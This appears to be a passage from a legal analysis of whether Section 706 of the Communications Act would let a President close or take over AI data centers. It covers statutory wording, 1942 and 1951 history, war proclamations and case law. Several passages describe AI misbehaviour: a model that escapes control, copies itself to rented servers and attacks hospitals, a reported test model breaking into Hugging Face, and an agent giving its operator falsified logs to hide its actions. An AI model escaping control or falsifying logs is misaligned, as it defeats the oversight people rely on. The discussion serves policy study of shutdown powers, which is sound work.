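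| Inference service for remote users | It exists to receive questions and deliver answers by wire | Composing an answer is separate from sending it | Against, narrowly, for the processors; for, at the network edge | The service stops |
| Cloud region with email, calls and messaging | It stores and forwards messages on shared machines | Much of the work is computing, and a region is many buildings | For, in buildings that handle many messages; against, in the others | All remote customers lose access; local computing can continue |
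| Building where carriers interconnect | It does the job of a telephone exchange | The AI tenant's space is separate from the carriers' equipment | For, if the AI company is a minor tenant | Every network in the building loses its connections |
| One run over several sites | The run depends on long-distance fiber between states | The fiber serves the computing | For the fiber; against for the processors | A conventional run stalls; a run like Google's may continue |
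| A company's own closed cluster | The power covers private wires, with or without customers | Signals inside one machine are not messages to anyone | Against, most clearly if the cluster is air-gapped | Little or none |

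## The radio subsection as another route to data centers

The wire power requires the President to proclaim a threat of war, which would be hard to do if the danger came from an American company's model and no foreign country was involved. But any proclaimed national emergency is enough for the radio power in subsection (c). This probably explains why AI policy writers who have considered Section 706 have focused on (c), even though AI data centers send nearly all their data by cable.

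### The 2024 proposals

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, July 2024), a memo for the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, surveyed laws that the government might use to track and license the most advanced AI. It suggested that under subsection (c) a President might close or seize "networked computers or data centers used to run AI systems capable of aiding navigation". That power could conceivably support a licensing program during an emergency, presumably because only companies that met the government's conditions could stay open.

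In a footnote, Bullock and colleagues write that the statute's definition of "device" technically includes many modern computers, because they emit radiation in the listed range and people can use them as navigational aids. They add that the definition may exclude some servers, because those servers send and receive data through optical fiber, and would exclude future devices that operate above 100 GHz.

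The survey rated the power as unlikely to be used, since courts might not apply it to AI and nobody had tried anything similar. It included unlikely options on purpose. It rated export controls, the authority behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic, as likely to be used again.

In June 2024, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress and the group Governing for Impact made a more modest proposal in *The White House*, a chapter of their joint report. The chapter proposed that the National Security Council plan for AI emergencies, such as trading programs that all sell the same asset at once and crash the stock market. The plan could identify situations in which the President might use subsection (c) to suspend or amend the rules for wireless devices. The two groups called the bounds of this power "quite broad" because smartphones and many other everyday devices emit electromagnetic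 radiation. They offered the idea as a starting point for discussion and suggested asking the Justice Department for a published opinion on the plan's legality.

Bullock and colleagues therefore focused on shutting down machines, while the Center for American Progress focused on changing rules. Neither discussed the wire power in subsection (d), although it has no navigation condition and is a better fit for a data center full of cables.

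No prominent AI proposal since then appears to rely on (c) or (d). The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, would have the Department of Homeland Security require AI companies to maintain the ability to stop inference and cut off users. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law instead connects Section 706 with data centers through subsection (a), warning that a President could use wartime priority orders to slow the data centers behind disfavored online platforms.

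### What Congress did in 1951

The navigation condition dates from the early Cold War. Some Americans feared that Soviet bombers would steer by the signals of commercial broadcasting stations, according to TIME's *Defense*. A broadcasting station makes a good beacon because its position is public and its signal is strong. A crew with a direction-finding antenna can follow the signal to the station.

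At the Defense Department's request, Senator Ed Johnson introduced a bill that would have let the President control broadcasting and other radiation whenever he "deems it advisable in the interest of national security". Broadcasters and manufacturers replied that Section 706(c) already covered radio stations and that the bill's loose wording was potentially "very dangerous" (Osbon, 1951, *Radio-TV Control*). The Senate commerce committee held hearings on the bill in January and February 1951, then offered a substitute that amended that subsection instead.

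The substitute let the President close "any device" capable of emitting radiation between 10 kHz and 100 GHz. It had no condition about navigation or distance, so it would have covered a wide range of ordinary equipment. The FCC's *Eighteenth Annual Report*, for fiscal year 1952, lists electric razors, heating blankets, fluorescent lights, arc welders and car ignition systems among the items that emit radiation.

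David Smith of the electronics company Philco, speaking for radio and television manufacturers, suggested limiting the power to devices whose radiation reached more than half a mile. By early March the committee was considering a limit of perhaps five, ten or even 50 miles, according to Broadcasting Telecasting's *Signal Control* (1951). The law Congress passed in October covers only devices "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles".

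This history seriously weakens the case for applying (c) to computers. The February draft would almost certainly have covered a server, because nearly all electronics emit some radiation in that range. Congress then narrowed the draft, and a court that gave the navigation condition little effect would in practice restore it.

President Truman used the new wording within seven weeks. His *Executive Order 10312* (Truman Library), dated December 10, 1951, delegated his authority under subsection (c) to the FCC so that it could plan to silence stations or change how they operated during an attack. The order relied on the national emergency Truman had proclaimed a year earlier, during the Korean War. It did not let the FCC take over stations, remove their equipment or control their programs. The resulting system, called Conelrad, lasted nearly twelve years. In an attack, regular broadcasting would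 have stopped while some stations gave instructions on two special frequencies.

Bullock and colleagues' statement that subsection (c) "has never been utilized" is therefore too broad, especially since the government also closed radio stations during World War II. But nobody seems to have used the power against a computer, so their conclusion that such a use would be unprecedented still holds.

### What makes a device a navigational aid

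Bullock and colleagues seem to apply the navigation condition to what a computer can do. On that reading, a data center qualifies if it runs an AI system that can help someone find their way. Most chatbots can give directions, even to users thousands of miles away, so most inference services would qualify. The grammar allows this reading because "which is suitable" can describe the device as a whole and not just its radiation.

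The history supports a narrower reading, in which the navigator must steer by the device's own signal. The Senate committee considered a five-mile limit while discussing how far a device's radiation traveled. Truman's order likewise concerned the use of stations' "electromagnetic radiations" to guide hostile aircraft and missiles.

The broader reading also makes the frequency range pointless. If a computer qualified because it could work out a route, it wouldn't matter whether it emitted radiation between 10 kHz and 100 GHz. Even if a court accepted that reading, it would fit a training cluster badly, because a model still in training isn't being used for navigation.

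### A data center's stray signals at five miles

On the narrower reading, a data center qualifies only if an aircraft could steer by its stray radiation from more than five miles away. A rough calculation suggests this is very unlikely.

An FCC rule, 47 C.F.R. § 15.109, limits the radiation from digital equipment sold for commercial use. Between 88 and 216 megahertz, the limit is 150 microvolts per meter (a measure of signal strength) at a distance of 10 meters. That range includes the frequencies of VOR stations, the ground beacons that pilots use to find their bearing. International aviation standards call for a VOR signal of about 90 microvolts per meter at the edge of the station's service area.

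In open space, this measure of strength falls in proportion to distance. Five miles is about 8,047 meters, so a single machine at the legal limit would produce:

150 × (10 ÷ 8,047) ≈ 0.19 microvolts per meter

That is about 480 times weaker than the beacon standard. A 5-kilowatt AM station, the kind of transmitter that worried officials in 1951, produces tens of thousands of microvolts per meter at the same distance.

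A data center contains many machines, though, and the limit applies to each one. Their stray signals are not synchronized, so the combined strength grows only with the square root of the number of machines.

| Machines, all at the legal limit | Signal at five miles, microvolts per meter | Share of the beacon standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 21% |
| 230,000 | 90 | 100% |

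These figures favor the government's case because they assume that every machine emits the maximum on the same frequency and that no walls or metal racks block the signal. Real equipment has to stay below the limit, and its emissions cover many frequencies. Several processors usually share a server, so the largest AI sites, which have hundreds of thousands of processors, have fewer servers than that.

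The calculation doesn't completely rule out a data center as a beacon. A hostile crew with sensitive direction-finding equipment could use a weaker signal than civil aviation requires, and the statute sets no minimum strength. However, the government would need measurements from the particular site. A large factory with enough electronic equipment might also pass the same test, and the navigation condition would then no longer exclude much of the ordinary equipment that Congress left out in 1951.

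### Servers connected by optical fiber

Long-distance fiber usually carries infrared light at about 193,000 GHz, roughly 1,900 times the statute's ceiling of 100 GHz. Many shorter links inside data centers use even higher frequencies. The light also stays inside the glass, so aircraft could not use it to navigate.

Bullock and colleagues are right that the fiber signal falls outside (c), but this does not exclude the server at the end of the fiber. The statute covers any device "capable of emitting" in the listed range, and a server's processors, memory and power supply emit stray radiation far below 100 GHz, however its data leaves the building. A future device that operates above 100 GHz would also meet the frequency requirement, unless it emits nothing at lower frequencies. The obstacle in each case is the navigation condition, which applies equally to a server with copper cables.

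### The radio equipment a data center does have

Some data centers have Wi-Fi, a rooftop microwave link or a transmitting satellite dish. The President could probably close this equipment during a national emergency, because Section 706(c) covers "any station for radio communication" as well as navigational devices. Truman's order defined a station to include any station for radio communication "and also" any device suitable for navigation, so under that order only the devices had to be suitable for navigation.

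Closing a rooftop radio link would rarely matter much to an AI company whose main connection is fiber. The government might argue that the antenna makes the whole building a radio station, but that argument has the same weakness as calling a hospital a telephone facility because it has a switchboard.

A President could do more by closing cell towers, which are plainly radio stations. That would block access to AI services over mobile networks, but it would also block ordinary mobile calls. Anyone with a wired connection could still use the services, and training runs would continue unaffected.

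### Changing the rules for devices

In the U.S. Code, subsection (c) also lets the President suspend or amend FCC rules for "any or all stations or devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". This power has no frequency range or navigation condition, so it covers practically every server. The Center for American Progress based its suggestion on it. But it is difficult to find a rule whose suspension or amendment would stop an AI system.

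The FCC's emission rules for computers exist to prevent interference with radio communication. If the President suspended them, manufacturers could sell servers that emit more radiation, but no server would have to shut down. Amending the rules looks more promising, because the President might cut the limit from 150 microvolts per meter to a thousandth of that, which would put almost every data center in violation.

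Subsection (g) largely prevents this, because the President may not make any amendment that the FCC could not lawfully make. Section 302 of the Act lets the FCC adopt reasonable rules about a device's potential to cause harmful interference. If servers were disrupting air traffic control, the President could probably tighten their emission limits. But a limit meant to stop a dangerous training run would have nothing to do with interference, so the FCC would have no authority to adopt it.

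Subsection (g) restricts amendments but does not mention suspensions, so the President may be able to get around it by suspending FCC rules that grant permission. For example, Section 301 of the Act generally prohibits radio transmission without a license, but FCC rules allow people to use Wi-Fi equipment without individual licenses. If the President suspended those rules, using Wi-Fi might become illegal.

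A government lawyer could try the same approach with servers, arguing that their stray radiation is also radio transmission and needs permission. In 1951, Justin Miller, president of the National Association of Broadcasters, asked the Senate committee to define "radio" in section 301 so that it covered "incidental radiations" from devices not primarily intended for communication. Miller apparently doubted that the existing wording covered them, and the October law did not include the definition, which makes this argument harder. If stray radiation is not radio transmission under section 301, suspending the FCC's emission rules would leave the servers free to operate.

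## The required proclamation of a state or threat of war

A President who wanted to close an AI facility would probably have to rely on the wire power, which has a narrower trigger, because the radio power offers so little against such a facility. No court appears to have interpreted the wire power's trigger. The closest rulings concern the government's takeover of telephones and cables in 1918 and the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which President Trump invoked in 2025 against a Venezuelan gang.

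### Three conditions

Subsection (d) requires the President to proclaim that "there exists a state or threat of war involving the United States". The President must also judge that the particular step is necessary for national security and defense. Bombing another country does not count as a proclamation. Even after a proclamation, the President cannot close a building under the subsection without judging the closure necessary.

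A speech or a letter to Congress probably isn't a proclamation. A court might accept an executive order that contained the right finding, since the Act doesn't prescribe a form.

A "state of war" probably doesn't need a declaration by Congress. Unlike the Alien Enemies Act, subsection (d) doesn't refer to a "declared war". The 1947 law that ended the wartime use of Section 706, as recorded in the U.S. Code, referred to "any state of war theretofore declared by Congress". If only Congress could create a state of war, the words "declared by Congress" would have been unnecessary. Requiring a declaration would also leave the "state of war" provision almost unused, because Congress last declared war during World War II, according to Dawn's *How US presidents battle Congress for war powers*.

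"Threat of war" is looser, and could mean either a threat that someone has made, such as an ultimatum, or a danger that war will break out. The second meaning seems more likely, since Congress wrote the phrase within weeks of an attack that came without an ultimatum. But there is always some danger of war between nuclear powers, so the phrase must mean more than a bare possibility to exclude anything.

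The words "involving the United States", which do not appear in the radio power, rule out wars between other countries. In early 1940, when Britain and Germany were at war, Franklin Roosevelt could have closed radio stations just to preserve American neutrality. To close a cable office under today's subsection (d), he would have had to proclaim that the war threatened to involve the United States.

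An owner would have great difficulty challenging the President's judgment of necessity, because subsection (d) lets him act "if he deems it necessary". The Supreme Court considered similar words in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), where a statute let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever the director deemed it "necessary or advisable". The Court held that this wording left judges no standard for reviewing the decision under ordinary administrative law, though the employee could still raise constitutional claims. In subsection (d), however, "deems" applies only to the step the President takes, not to the existence of a war.

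### The missing words about disaster and emergency

When Congress wrote subsection (d) in 1942, the President could already invoke the radio power by proclaiming war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national ...". Congress kept only war and the threat of war in subsection (d), and narrowed both by adding "involving the United States".

Courts usually presume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes words in one provision and omits them from the next. The Supreme Court had read another part of the same Act this way in the 1939 wiretapping case. Congress also had a good opportunity in 1951 to add to the circumstances that trigger the wire power, because it was amending the radio power during a proclaimed national emergency, but it left them unchanged.

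This inference is uncertain because the House committee described the bill as giving the President substantially the same power over wires as over radio, and legislators whose country had just entered a world war may not have been thinking about disasters such as floods. But someone had to remove items from the list, and a deliberate choice explains that better than an oversight.

### The National Emergencies Act

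Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control statutes that give the President special powers during a national emergency. The President has to declare the emergency, send the declaration to Congress, publish it and name the statutes that the government will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, which the President can veto.

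These procedures apply when a President uses the radio power because of an "other national emergency". They probably don't apply to the wire power, which depends on war or the threat of it. The 1976 Act distinguishes national emergencies from war. Its record-keeping rules cover both a national emergency declared by the President and a war declared by Congress, while its rules on renewal and termination mention only emergencies.

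An owner could argue that a threat of war amounts to a national emergency, and that Congress wanted to stop presidents from using old proclamations to justify new powers for decades afterward. This argument has some appeal when Congress has not declared war. But subsection (d) contains its own time limit, so a court would have less reason to apply one from the 1976 law. A careful White House might follow the 1976 procedures anyway, since declaring an emergency alongside the threat of war would add little burden.

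### Conaty's argument about the word "war"

Matthew Conaty, a former FCC lawyer now at the University of Pennsylvania, has made the fullest recent argument that Section 706 is dangerous because nobody has defined "war". In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, Conaty writes that neither case law nor legislative history explains what "the continuance of a war" means. The FCC's rules define a wartime emergency circularly, as an event that permits the President to use the war powers in Section 706.

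In *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, Reissman reports that Conaty thinks a President could stretch the word "war" to cover police actions, special operations and conflicts in cyberspace. In the GBH interview, Conaty said the drafters left the President to decide when the nation is at war. The proposed remedy is for Congress to define "war" by reference to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a President may keep forces in hostilities without congressional approval.

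All of this concerns subsection (a), on priority for essential messages. That subsection applies during "a war in which the United States is engaged" and does not require a proclamation. The wire power does, so a President would at least have to claim publicly that a state or threat of war exists. But Conaty's worry is in one way greater for the wire power, because a threat of war is even harder to define than a war.

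### Hostilities with a country that has nothing to do with AI

One example is the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026 with Operation Epic Fury, according to Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution* (2026). Lawfare (2026) observed in May that Congress had not authorized it. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* that the Senate voted 50 to 48 on June 23 for a House resolution directing the President to stop the war. It was the first such measure to pass both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). The fighting continued, and in late November Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, described the administration as still pursuing the war.

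A President could easily proclaim a state of war on these facts. The lack of authorization bears on whether the President may lawfully fight, which is separate from whether a war exists. Subsection (d) makes no exception for unauthorized wars, though it seems perverse that a President could gain power over private buildings by fighting a war that both chambers voted to stop.

The spring ceasefire shows how a threat of war can exist without a state of war. On May 1, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" but that the threat from Iran "remains significant", according to PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve iran war doesn't apply* (2026). Proclaiming a state of war that day would have contradicted the letter, while proclaiming a threat of war would have been fairly consistent with it.

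### A rival state that steals a model or races to build one

Stealing a model is espionage, and countries spy on one another constantly without going to war. An arms race isn't clearly a threat of war either. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, but President Truman did not proclaim a national emergency until December 1950, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War.

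The government would have a better case if it had evidence that the rival meant to attack once its model was ready. It might also have a case if the United States were preparing to bomb the rival's data centers, since that could start a war. Subsection (d) does not specify which side would fire first, so a President could in principle proclaim a threat that came partly from American plans.

Closing an American data center would make more sense as a response to theft than to a race, since in a race it would slow the American side. If a foreign intelligence service were copying a model's weights out of the center, an order closing its outside lines would stop the copying. Such an order would fit the statute's purpose well, because the Justice Department was worried in 1941 about harmful messages leaving by cable, but the President would still need a threat of war to issue it.

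### A cyberattack by a state using AI

The use of AI makes little difference to whether an attack justifies the proclamation. A state that instructs a model to carry out an attack is as responsible as if its own programmers had done it. The amount of harm matters more. Stealing personnel files is not war in any ordinary sense, but opening a dam's gates and drowning the people below is hard to distinguish from bombing the dam. Shutting down the banks for a week falls in between.

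The Army lawyer Laura West expected few cyberattacks to qualify as a state or threat of war, while Conaty expects it to be hard to tell which ones do, because cyberwarfare has no visible battlefield. They may both be right, since West was describing what the phrase covers and Conaty how far a President could stretch it without being stopped.

A President might also argue that a smaller attack threatens war because the United States intends to retaliate with force, or because the attack looks like preparation for an invasion. Much of the evidence would be secret, and attackers try to hide who they are, so a court would probably accept the President's account of who was responsible.

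If the foreign state were running its model on rented machines in a Virginia data center, shutting down those machines would be a response to the attack itself.

### A domestic AI system with no foreign enemy

Suppose an American company loses control of a model, which copies itself to rented servers and begins to disable hospitals and power companies, with no foreign government involved. Many people who write about AI shutdowns worry about this situation, but it is the worst fit for the wire trigger, which requires a proclamation of a state or threat of war.

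A war does not have to be with a foreign country. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court accepted that the Civil War was a war, although Congress had not declared it and the enemy consisted of American states. A government lawyer might therefore argue that an AI system that attacks infrastructure and resists shutdown is also an enemy.

But the Confederacy had a government and an army. An out-of-control AI system is more like an epidemic, which can also spread and kill without being an enemy. The phrase "public peril or disaster" in the radio power describes such a system almost exactly, but Congress left those words out of subsection (d).

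The government has a better argument if the AI system's actions involve another country. If a model broke into a foreign missile command, as OpenAI's escaped test model broke into Hugging Face, that country might believe the U.S. government had ordered the attack and prepare to strike back. A threat of war involving the United States would then exist, even though neither government wanted one. The government would need evidence of the other country's reaction, and the argument fails if all the damage is in the United States.

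### What courts decided in 1919 and 1959

Two cases arose from the 1918 resolution that authorized Woodrow Wilson's takeover of the telephone and telegraph systems. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the state tried to stop telephone companies from charging rates that the Postmaster General had set for calls within South Dakota. The Supreme Court sided with the federal government. In a passage quoted in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article, the Court said judges could not review one objection because it alleged "not a want of power, but a mere excess or abuse of discretion".

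The case did not require a definition of "war", because Congress had declared war on Germany in 1917 and the resolution applied to "the present war". Conaty reads too much into it by concluding that the President has vast authority to define the term. The Court's distinction between lacking a power and abusing discretion may even help an owner, because the President lacks the power altogether if there is no war or threat of one.

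*Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson* (1919) is more worrying for an owner. The government took over the company's undersea cables in November 1918, as the fighting in Europe was ending, and the company could see no military reason for it. A federal trial court in New York refused to intervene. The decision, as quoted by Conaty, said Congress had put the property at the President's disposal "without inquiry as to the specific purposes which he might have in mind". The Supreme Court later ordered the case dismissed as moot because the government had returned the cables, so the ruling has no binding force.

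The other decision is *Bendix Aviation Corp. v. FCC* (1959). The FCC had reassigned radio bands for defense purposes without the usual public notice and comment. According to Conaty, the court rejected the company's objection and found a national emergency in the "increasing menace" of communist aggression. The court decided the case six years after the Korean War armistice, although Conaty calls it Korean War-era. Truman's proclamation of December 1950, which also used the phrase "increasing menace", was still formally in force. *Bendix* suggests that judges won't ask whether the conditions described in an old proclamation still exist. But the case concerned a national emergency and radio frequencies, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat a proclamation of war or threat of war used to control wire communications.

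### The Alien Enemies Act cases

In March 2025, Trump proclaimed that the gang Tren de Aragua was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government, and ordered the removal of its Venezuelan members. The Alien Enemies Act permits such removals during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out, attempts or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". The lawsuits that followed are the most recent test of how far a President's finding binds the courts.

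In April 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges may decide questions about the interpretation and constitutionality of the Alien Enemies Act. Judge Southwick (2025) applied that rule for a Fifth Circuit panel in *W.M.M. v. Trump*. He accepted all the President's findings about events, including the disputed claim that Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua. But he held that judges must decide whether those events amount to an invasion, and concluded that they did not. A proclamation that merely announced an "invasion" would not be enough, because the President must describe the events so that a court can compare them with the statute.

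That panel opinion lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear the case. The government meanwhile removed all three petitioners under ordinary immigration law. On August 13, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) dismissed the appeal in *W.M.M. v. Trump* as moot without deciding whether the proclamation was valid.

In a concurrence to Elrod's opinion, Judge James Ho agreed that the case was moot but defended the President. He argued that nobody thinks a court may question the basis for a declaration of war by Congress, so it makes no sense to question the basis for a President's proclamation of invasion. He added that the Act also covers threatened invasions, and that judges are badly placed to assess threats. The same argument could be made about a threat of war. No other judge joined the concurrence, although Judge Andrew Oldham also thought the challenge failed on the merits.

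Vladeck (2026), in *The End of the Alien Enemies*, considers the litigation a practical defeat for the government, because the government seems to have removed nobody under the Alien Enemies Act since March 15, 2025. But Vladeck notes that no binding appellate ruling rejects the proclamation or the theory behind it, and knows of no other appeal that might produce one. The next guidance may come from a border case. In November 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review what a different Trump proclamation of "invasion" allows the government to do to asylum seekers, according to Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*.

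The statutes in these cases differ in wording, which affects how much they reveal about subsection (d).

| Statute | What triggers the power | Who decides that the trigger exists |
|---|---|---|
| Militia Act of 1795 | Invasion, or imminent danger of it | The President alone, the Supreme Court held in 1827 |
| 1918 wire resolution | "The present war" | Not in dispute, since Congress had declared the war |
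| Alien Enemies Act | A declared war, invasion or incursion, *and* a proclamation of it | Unsettled |
| Subsection (d) | A proclamation that a state or threat of war exists | Undecided |

The government would emphasize the last two rows. The Alien Enemies Act requires an event and a proclamation of the event, while subsection (d), read literally, requires only the proclamation. On that reading, a judge would check only whether the President had issued the required proclamation.

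An owner would answer that the proclamation must concern a state or threat of war, and that describing a flood and calling it war does not meet that requirement. The panel took this approach in the gang case. It seems the better reading, because otherwise the President could use the wire power in any emergency by calling it a war. The President would still have a great deal of discretion. A judge who accepts all the stated facts and asks only whether they could be called a threat of war would probably reject the domestic AI case and uphold a proclamation about Iran.

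### Using a war with one country to close an unrelated data center

A President who feared a domestic AI system might therefore avoid arguing about whether the system is an enemy. The President could proclaim a state of war with Iran, which is easy to support, and then judge it necessary for national security to close a data center in Ohio that has no connection with Iran.

The wording of subsection (d) allows a closure that does not help in the war, as long as the President considers it necessary for "the national security and defense". The New York court's refusal in 1919 to ask about the President's purposes also supports this reading.

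The owner's best precedent is *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), which Southwick discusses at length. The governor of Texas declared that several counties were in a state of insurrection and used the National Guard to enforce limits on oil production there. The Supreme Court treated the governor's decision that troops were needed as conclusive, but it upheld an order against him because no military necessity could justify using the troops to restrict the plaintiffs' wells. By analogy, a court could accept that the country is at war with Iran and still ask whether the war has any connection to a data center in Ohio.

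*Sterling* is only a partial answer. The governor was using general powers under Texas law, whereas a President would have a federal statute that mentions closing facilities. An AI system that is attacking hospitals is also a security problem by any standard, so the President's judgment of necessity would be sincere. A judge who wanted to limit the power could hold that "national security and defense" means security in the proclaimed war. The time limit supports that reading, because a power that expires soon after a war was presumably meant for problems the war causes. But that reading adds a requirement that the drafters did not write, and courts have seldom limited a President that way in wartime.

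The wire power is hardest to use against a dangerous domestic AI system in peacetime, but a war on another continent may remove the main obstacle to using it.

### Proclamations in force in late 2026

No proclamation now in force appears to meet the condition. The 1947 law ended the World War II proclamations for purposes of Section 706, and the powers that rested on Truman's 1950 emergency expired in 1978 under the National Emergencies Act. Presidents have since declared dozens of emergencies, including one over Iran that dates from the 1979 hostage crisis. These orders mostly support economic sanctions, and they declare a national emergency rather than a state or threat of war.

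The March 2025 gang proclamation comes closest to meeting this requirement. It accuses Tren de Aragua of "conducting irregular warfare" and threatening an invasion on behalf of a foreign government, which a lawyer could argue describes a threat of war without using the term. But it invokes the Alien Enemies Act and makes no finding in the words of subsection (d). Its facts are also out of date because American forces have since arrested Nicolás Maduro, the president it accused. Vladeck wrote in August that the United States was not at war with Venezuela when Trump issued the proclamation and still was not.

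The war with Iran provides the factual basis for a proclamation, but Trump has apparently not issued one. The administration has addressed the war's legal status mainly through letters to Congress, and it has had a reason to avoid calling the conflict a war. The War Powers Resolution generally requires a President to withdraw forces after 60 days without authorization, and Trump responded in May that the hostilities had already ended. By July the war had escalated again, according to Associated Press' *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026), so that position had become harder to defend. Proclaiming a state of war would completely undercut it, but proclaiming a threat of war would do much less damage, and Trump could do that quickly without asking Congress.

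## What an order could require, and where the 1942 drafting no longer fits

If the President has issued a valid proclamation and a court accepts that an AI data center is a facility for wire communication, subsection (d) lets the President suspend or amend FCC rules, close the data center and remove its equipment, or put it under a government department. Congress chose these powers with telephone exchanges and cable offices in mind, and some suit a data center much better than others.

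### The three permitted acts at a data center

Suspending or amending FCC rules would accomplish as little here as under the radio power. The FCC licenses undersea cables, some of which belong to cloud companies, but it has no rules on how anyone trains or runs an AI model.

Closing the building is much more useful. The President may "cause the closing", so he could order the owner to shut the site down or send officials to do it. The "apparatus and equipment" he may remove would include the processors, but removing them is slow. A rack of 72 processors weighs more than a ton and has cooling pipes running into it, and a site with 100,000 processors would have about 1,400 such racks. In an emergency, the closure would have to stop the machines, and removal would mainly prevent the owner from restarting them.

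To use the processors elsewhere, the government would have to rely on the third power, which requires compensation. Subsection (g) also bars any action under the wire power whose effect would outlast that power, so the government would presumably have to return the processors. The same limit seems to rule out an order to delete a model's weights, since deletion is permanent. The President could instead have the drives holding the weights removed for as long as the power lasted, though the company might have a copy elsewhere.

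A takeover would not have to slow AI down. Under the third power, a President could run the military's own models on a company's processors. This use would be closer to what the government wanted in 1942, when its first plans for the wire power were about finding enough lines for the armed forces.

Section 706 doesn't make clear what a department would control besides the hardware. Subsection (d) covers a facility and its apparatus and equipment but doesn't mention information stored there. A telephone exchange in 1942 stored very little, whereas a model's weights may be worth more than the building that houses them. The government could argue that control of a facility includes whatever is on its drives. The owner could answer that weights are neither apparatus nor equipment. In a cloud region, many of the files also belong to customers who have nothing to do with the emergency.

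### How Wilson and Roosevelt used their powers

Presidents have generally left the existing staff in charge, except with radio in World War I. In April 1917, *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) directed the government to take exclusive control of the radio stations the Navy needed and allowed the rest to be closed.

Woodrow Wilson's takeover of the telephones and telegraphs in July 1918 was gentler. In a proclamation that the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reprinted in 1941, he put the systems under Postmaster General Albert Burleson from midnight on July 31, but told managers and employees to carry on as usual until Burleson ordered otherwise. The companies could also keep paying their regular dividends.

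On August 15, Burleson told telephone companies to limit extensions and improvements to war requirements and vital commercial needs, according to the newspaper report *Orders Issued to Companies*. Two companies serving the same area had to cooperate on extensions. Congress had not yet decided what should happen next when Burleson returned the lines on June 5, 1919. He still required the companies to keep their existing rates and not to discriminate against union members, as *Wire Systems Are in Owners Hands* reported.

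Franklin Roosevelt began with radio in World War II, issuing Executive Order 8964 (White House, *Radio stations. Executive order*, 1941) on December 10, 1941. It covered the use and closing of radio stations and priority for important messages. His order on wires, *Executive Order 9089* (Roosevelt, 1942), followed on March 6, 1942, less than six weeks after the wire power became law. It gave the Defense Communications Board authority to choose facilities for "use, control, supervision, inspection or closure" by the Army, the Navy or another agency.

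The board could pick individual facilities or whole "classes and types" of them. A similar order today might cover every data center above a certain computing capacity without naming any. Roosevelt also required, though the statute does not, that each action be essential to the conduct of the war and, as far as possible, avoid disrupting industry or civilian morale.

Roosevelt's order stated that the country was at war with Japan, Germany and Italy, then used the power without citing a separate proclamation of war. This supports the view that a President can make the required finding in the same document that orders the closure, although nobody had reason to dispute the finding in 1942.

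Roosevelt renamed the board the Board of War Communications in June 1942. The National Archives' *Records of the Board of War Communications* describes it as controlling the use of radio and wire, directing the closing of stations and facilities, and setting priorities. Frederick Joyce's description of Section 706 as rarely if ever invoked therefore fits recent decades better than the 1940s.

Some of the wartime orders were mild. Starting November 1, 1942, one that cited Executive Order 9089 sorted urgent long-distance telephone calls into priority groups. The first group included calls to arrange troop movements during combat. The order, printed in the broadcasting trade publication NAB Reports, applied to calls by listed people and agencies and left the telephone system running for everyone else.

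### A cap on computing, or a ban on one training run

A President might want an order milder than closure, such as one that stops a single training run while a hospital's records in the same building stay online, or one that limits how many processors a developer may use. Subsection (d) mentions neither kind of order, and in 2010 the Senate's homeland security committee was unsure whether Section 706 allowed anything less than a shutdown.

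A power to close a whole facility arguably includes a power to close part of it. The 1918 resolution covered systems "or any part thereof", and Congress left those words out in 1942. Roosevelt's order nonetheless covered facilities "or portions thereof". If he was right, a President could order half the racks in a building switched off, which would be a crude cap on computing. A ban on one training run is harder to justify this way because a run is an activity and can move from one rack to another.

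The power of control is a better basis. The President could put a data center under the Commerce Department, leave its engineers in place and issue a regulation forbidding the run. Burleson's limit on telephone extensions is a good precedent, since he restricted the growth of a system that its owners' employees still ran. But he acted under the broader wording of the 1918 resolution, which let the President "supervise" the systems and operate them in whatever way was "needful or desirable". In 1942 Congress wrote only "use or control", although the House committee had just reprinted the older text.

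Roosevelt put "supervision" back into his order and added "inspection". A court might give that some weight, because he had signed the statute only weeks before and his officials had helped to design it. But his lawyers may just have reused familiar wording, and no court appears to have tested it. If inspection is allowed, it could be the most useful of the lesser orders, because officials could look at a company's training records before deciding whether to close anything.

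The telephone-call order is weaker support than it looks. Subsection (a) separately allows priority orders to carriers during a war, so the board may not have needed the wire power. The order also concerned which messages a line should carry first, and telling a developer which calculations to perform is a different kind of command, even if the building qualifies as a communication facility. An owner could argue that "control" of the facility means control of its communications. But the text refers to control of the *facility*, and a court that had already accepted that the whole building qualifies might find it odd to exclude most of what happens inside.

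A cap's effectiveness also depends on the accuracy of the government's information. Colgan and colleagues imagine an AI agent that breaks into hospitals and utilities and gives its operator falsified logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong. A department that left the operator's staff in charge, as Wilson and Roosevelt did, could receive the same false logs. Inspectors could measure the site's electricity use themselves, but that would show only how heavily the processors were being used, not what they were running.

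### Who would give the orders today

The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy would probably be in charge, because Trump (2020) delegated the President's Section 706 authority to the director in *Executive Order 13961*. Eight years earlier, in *Executive Order 13618*, Obama (2012) had asked the director and the President's homeland security adviser only to recommend how he should use Section 706, and to monitor its use if he ever delegated it.

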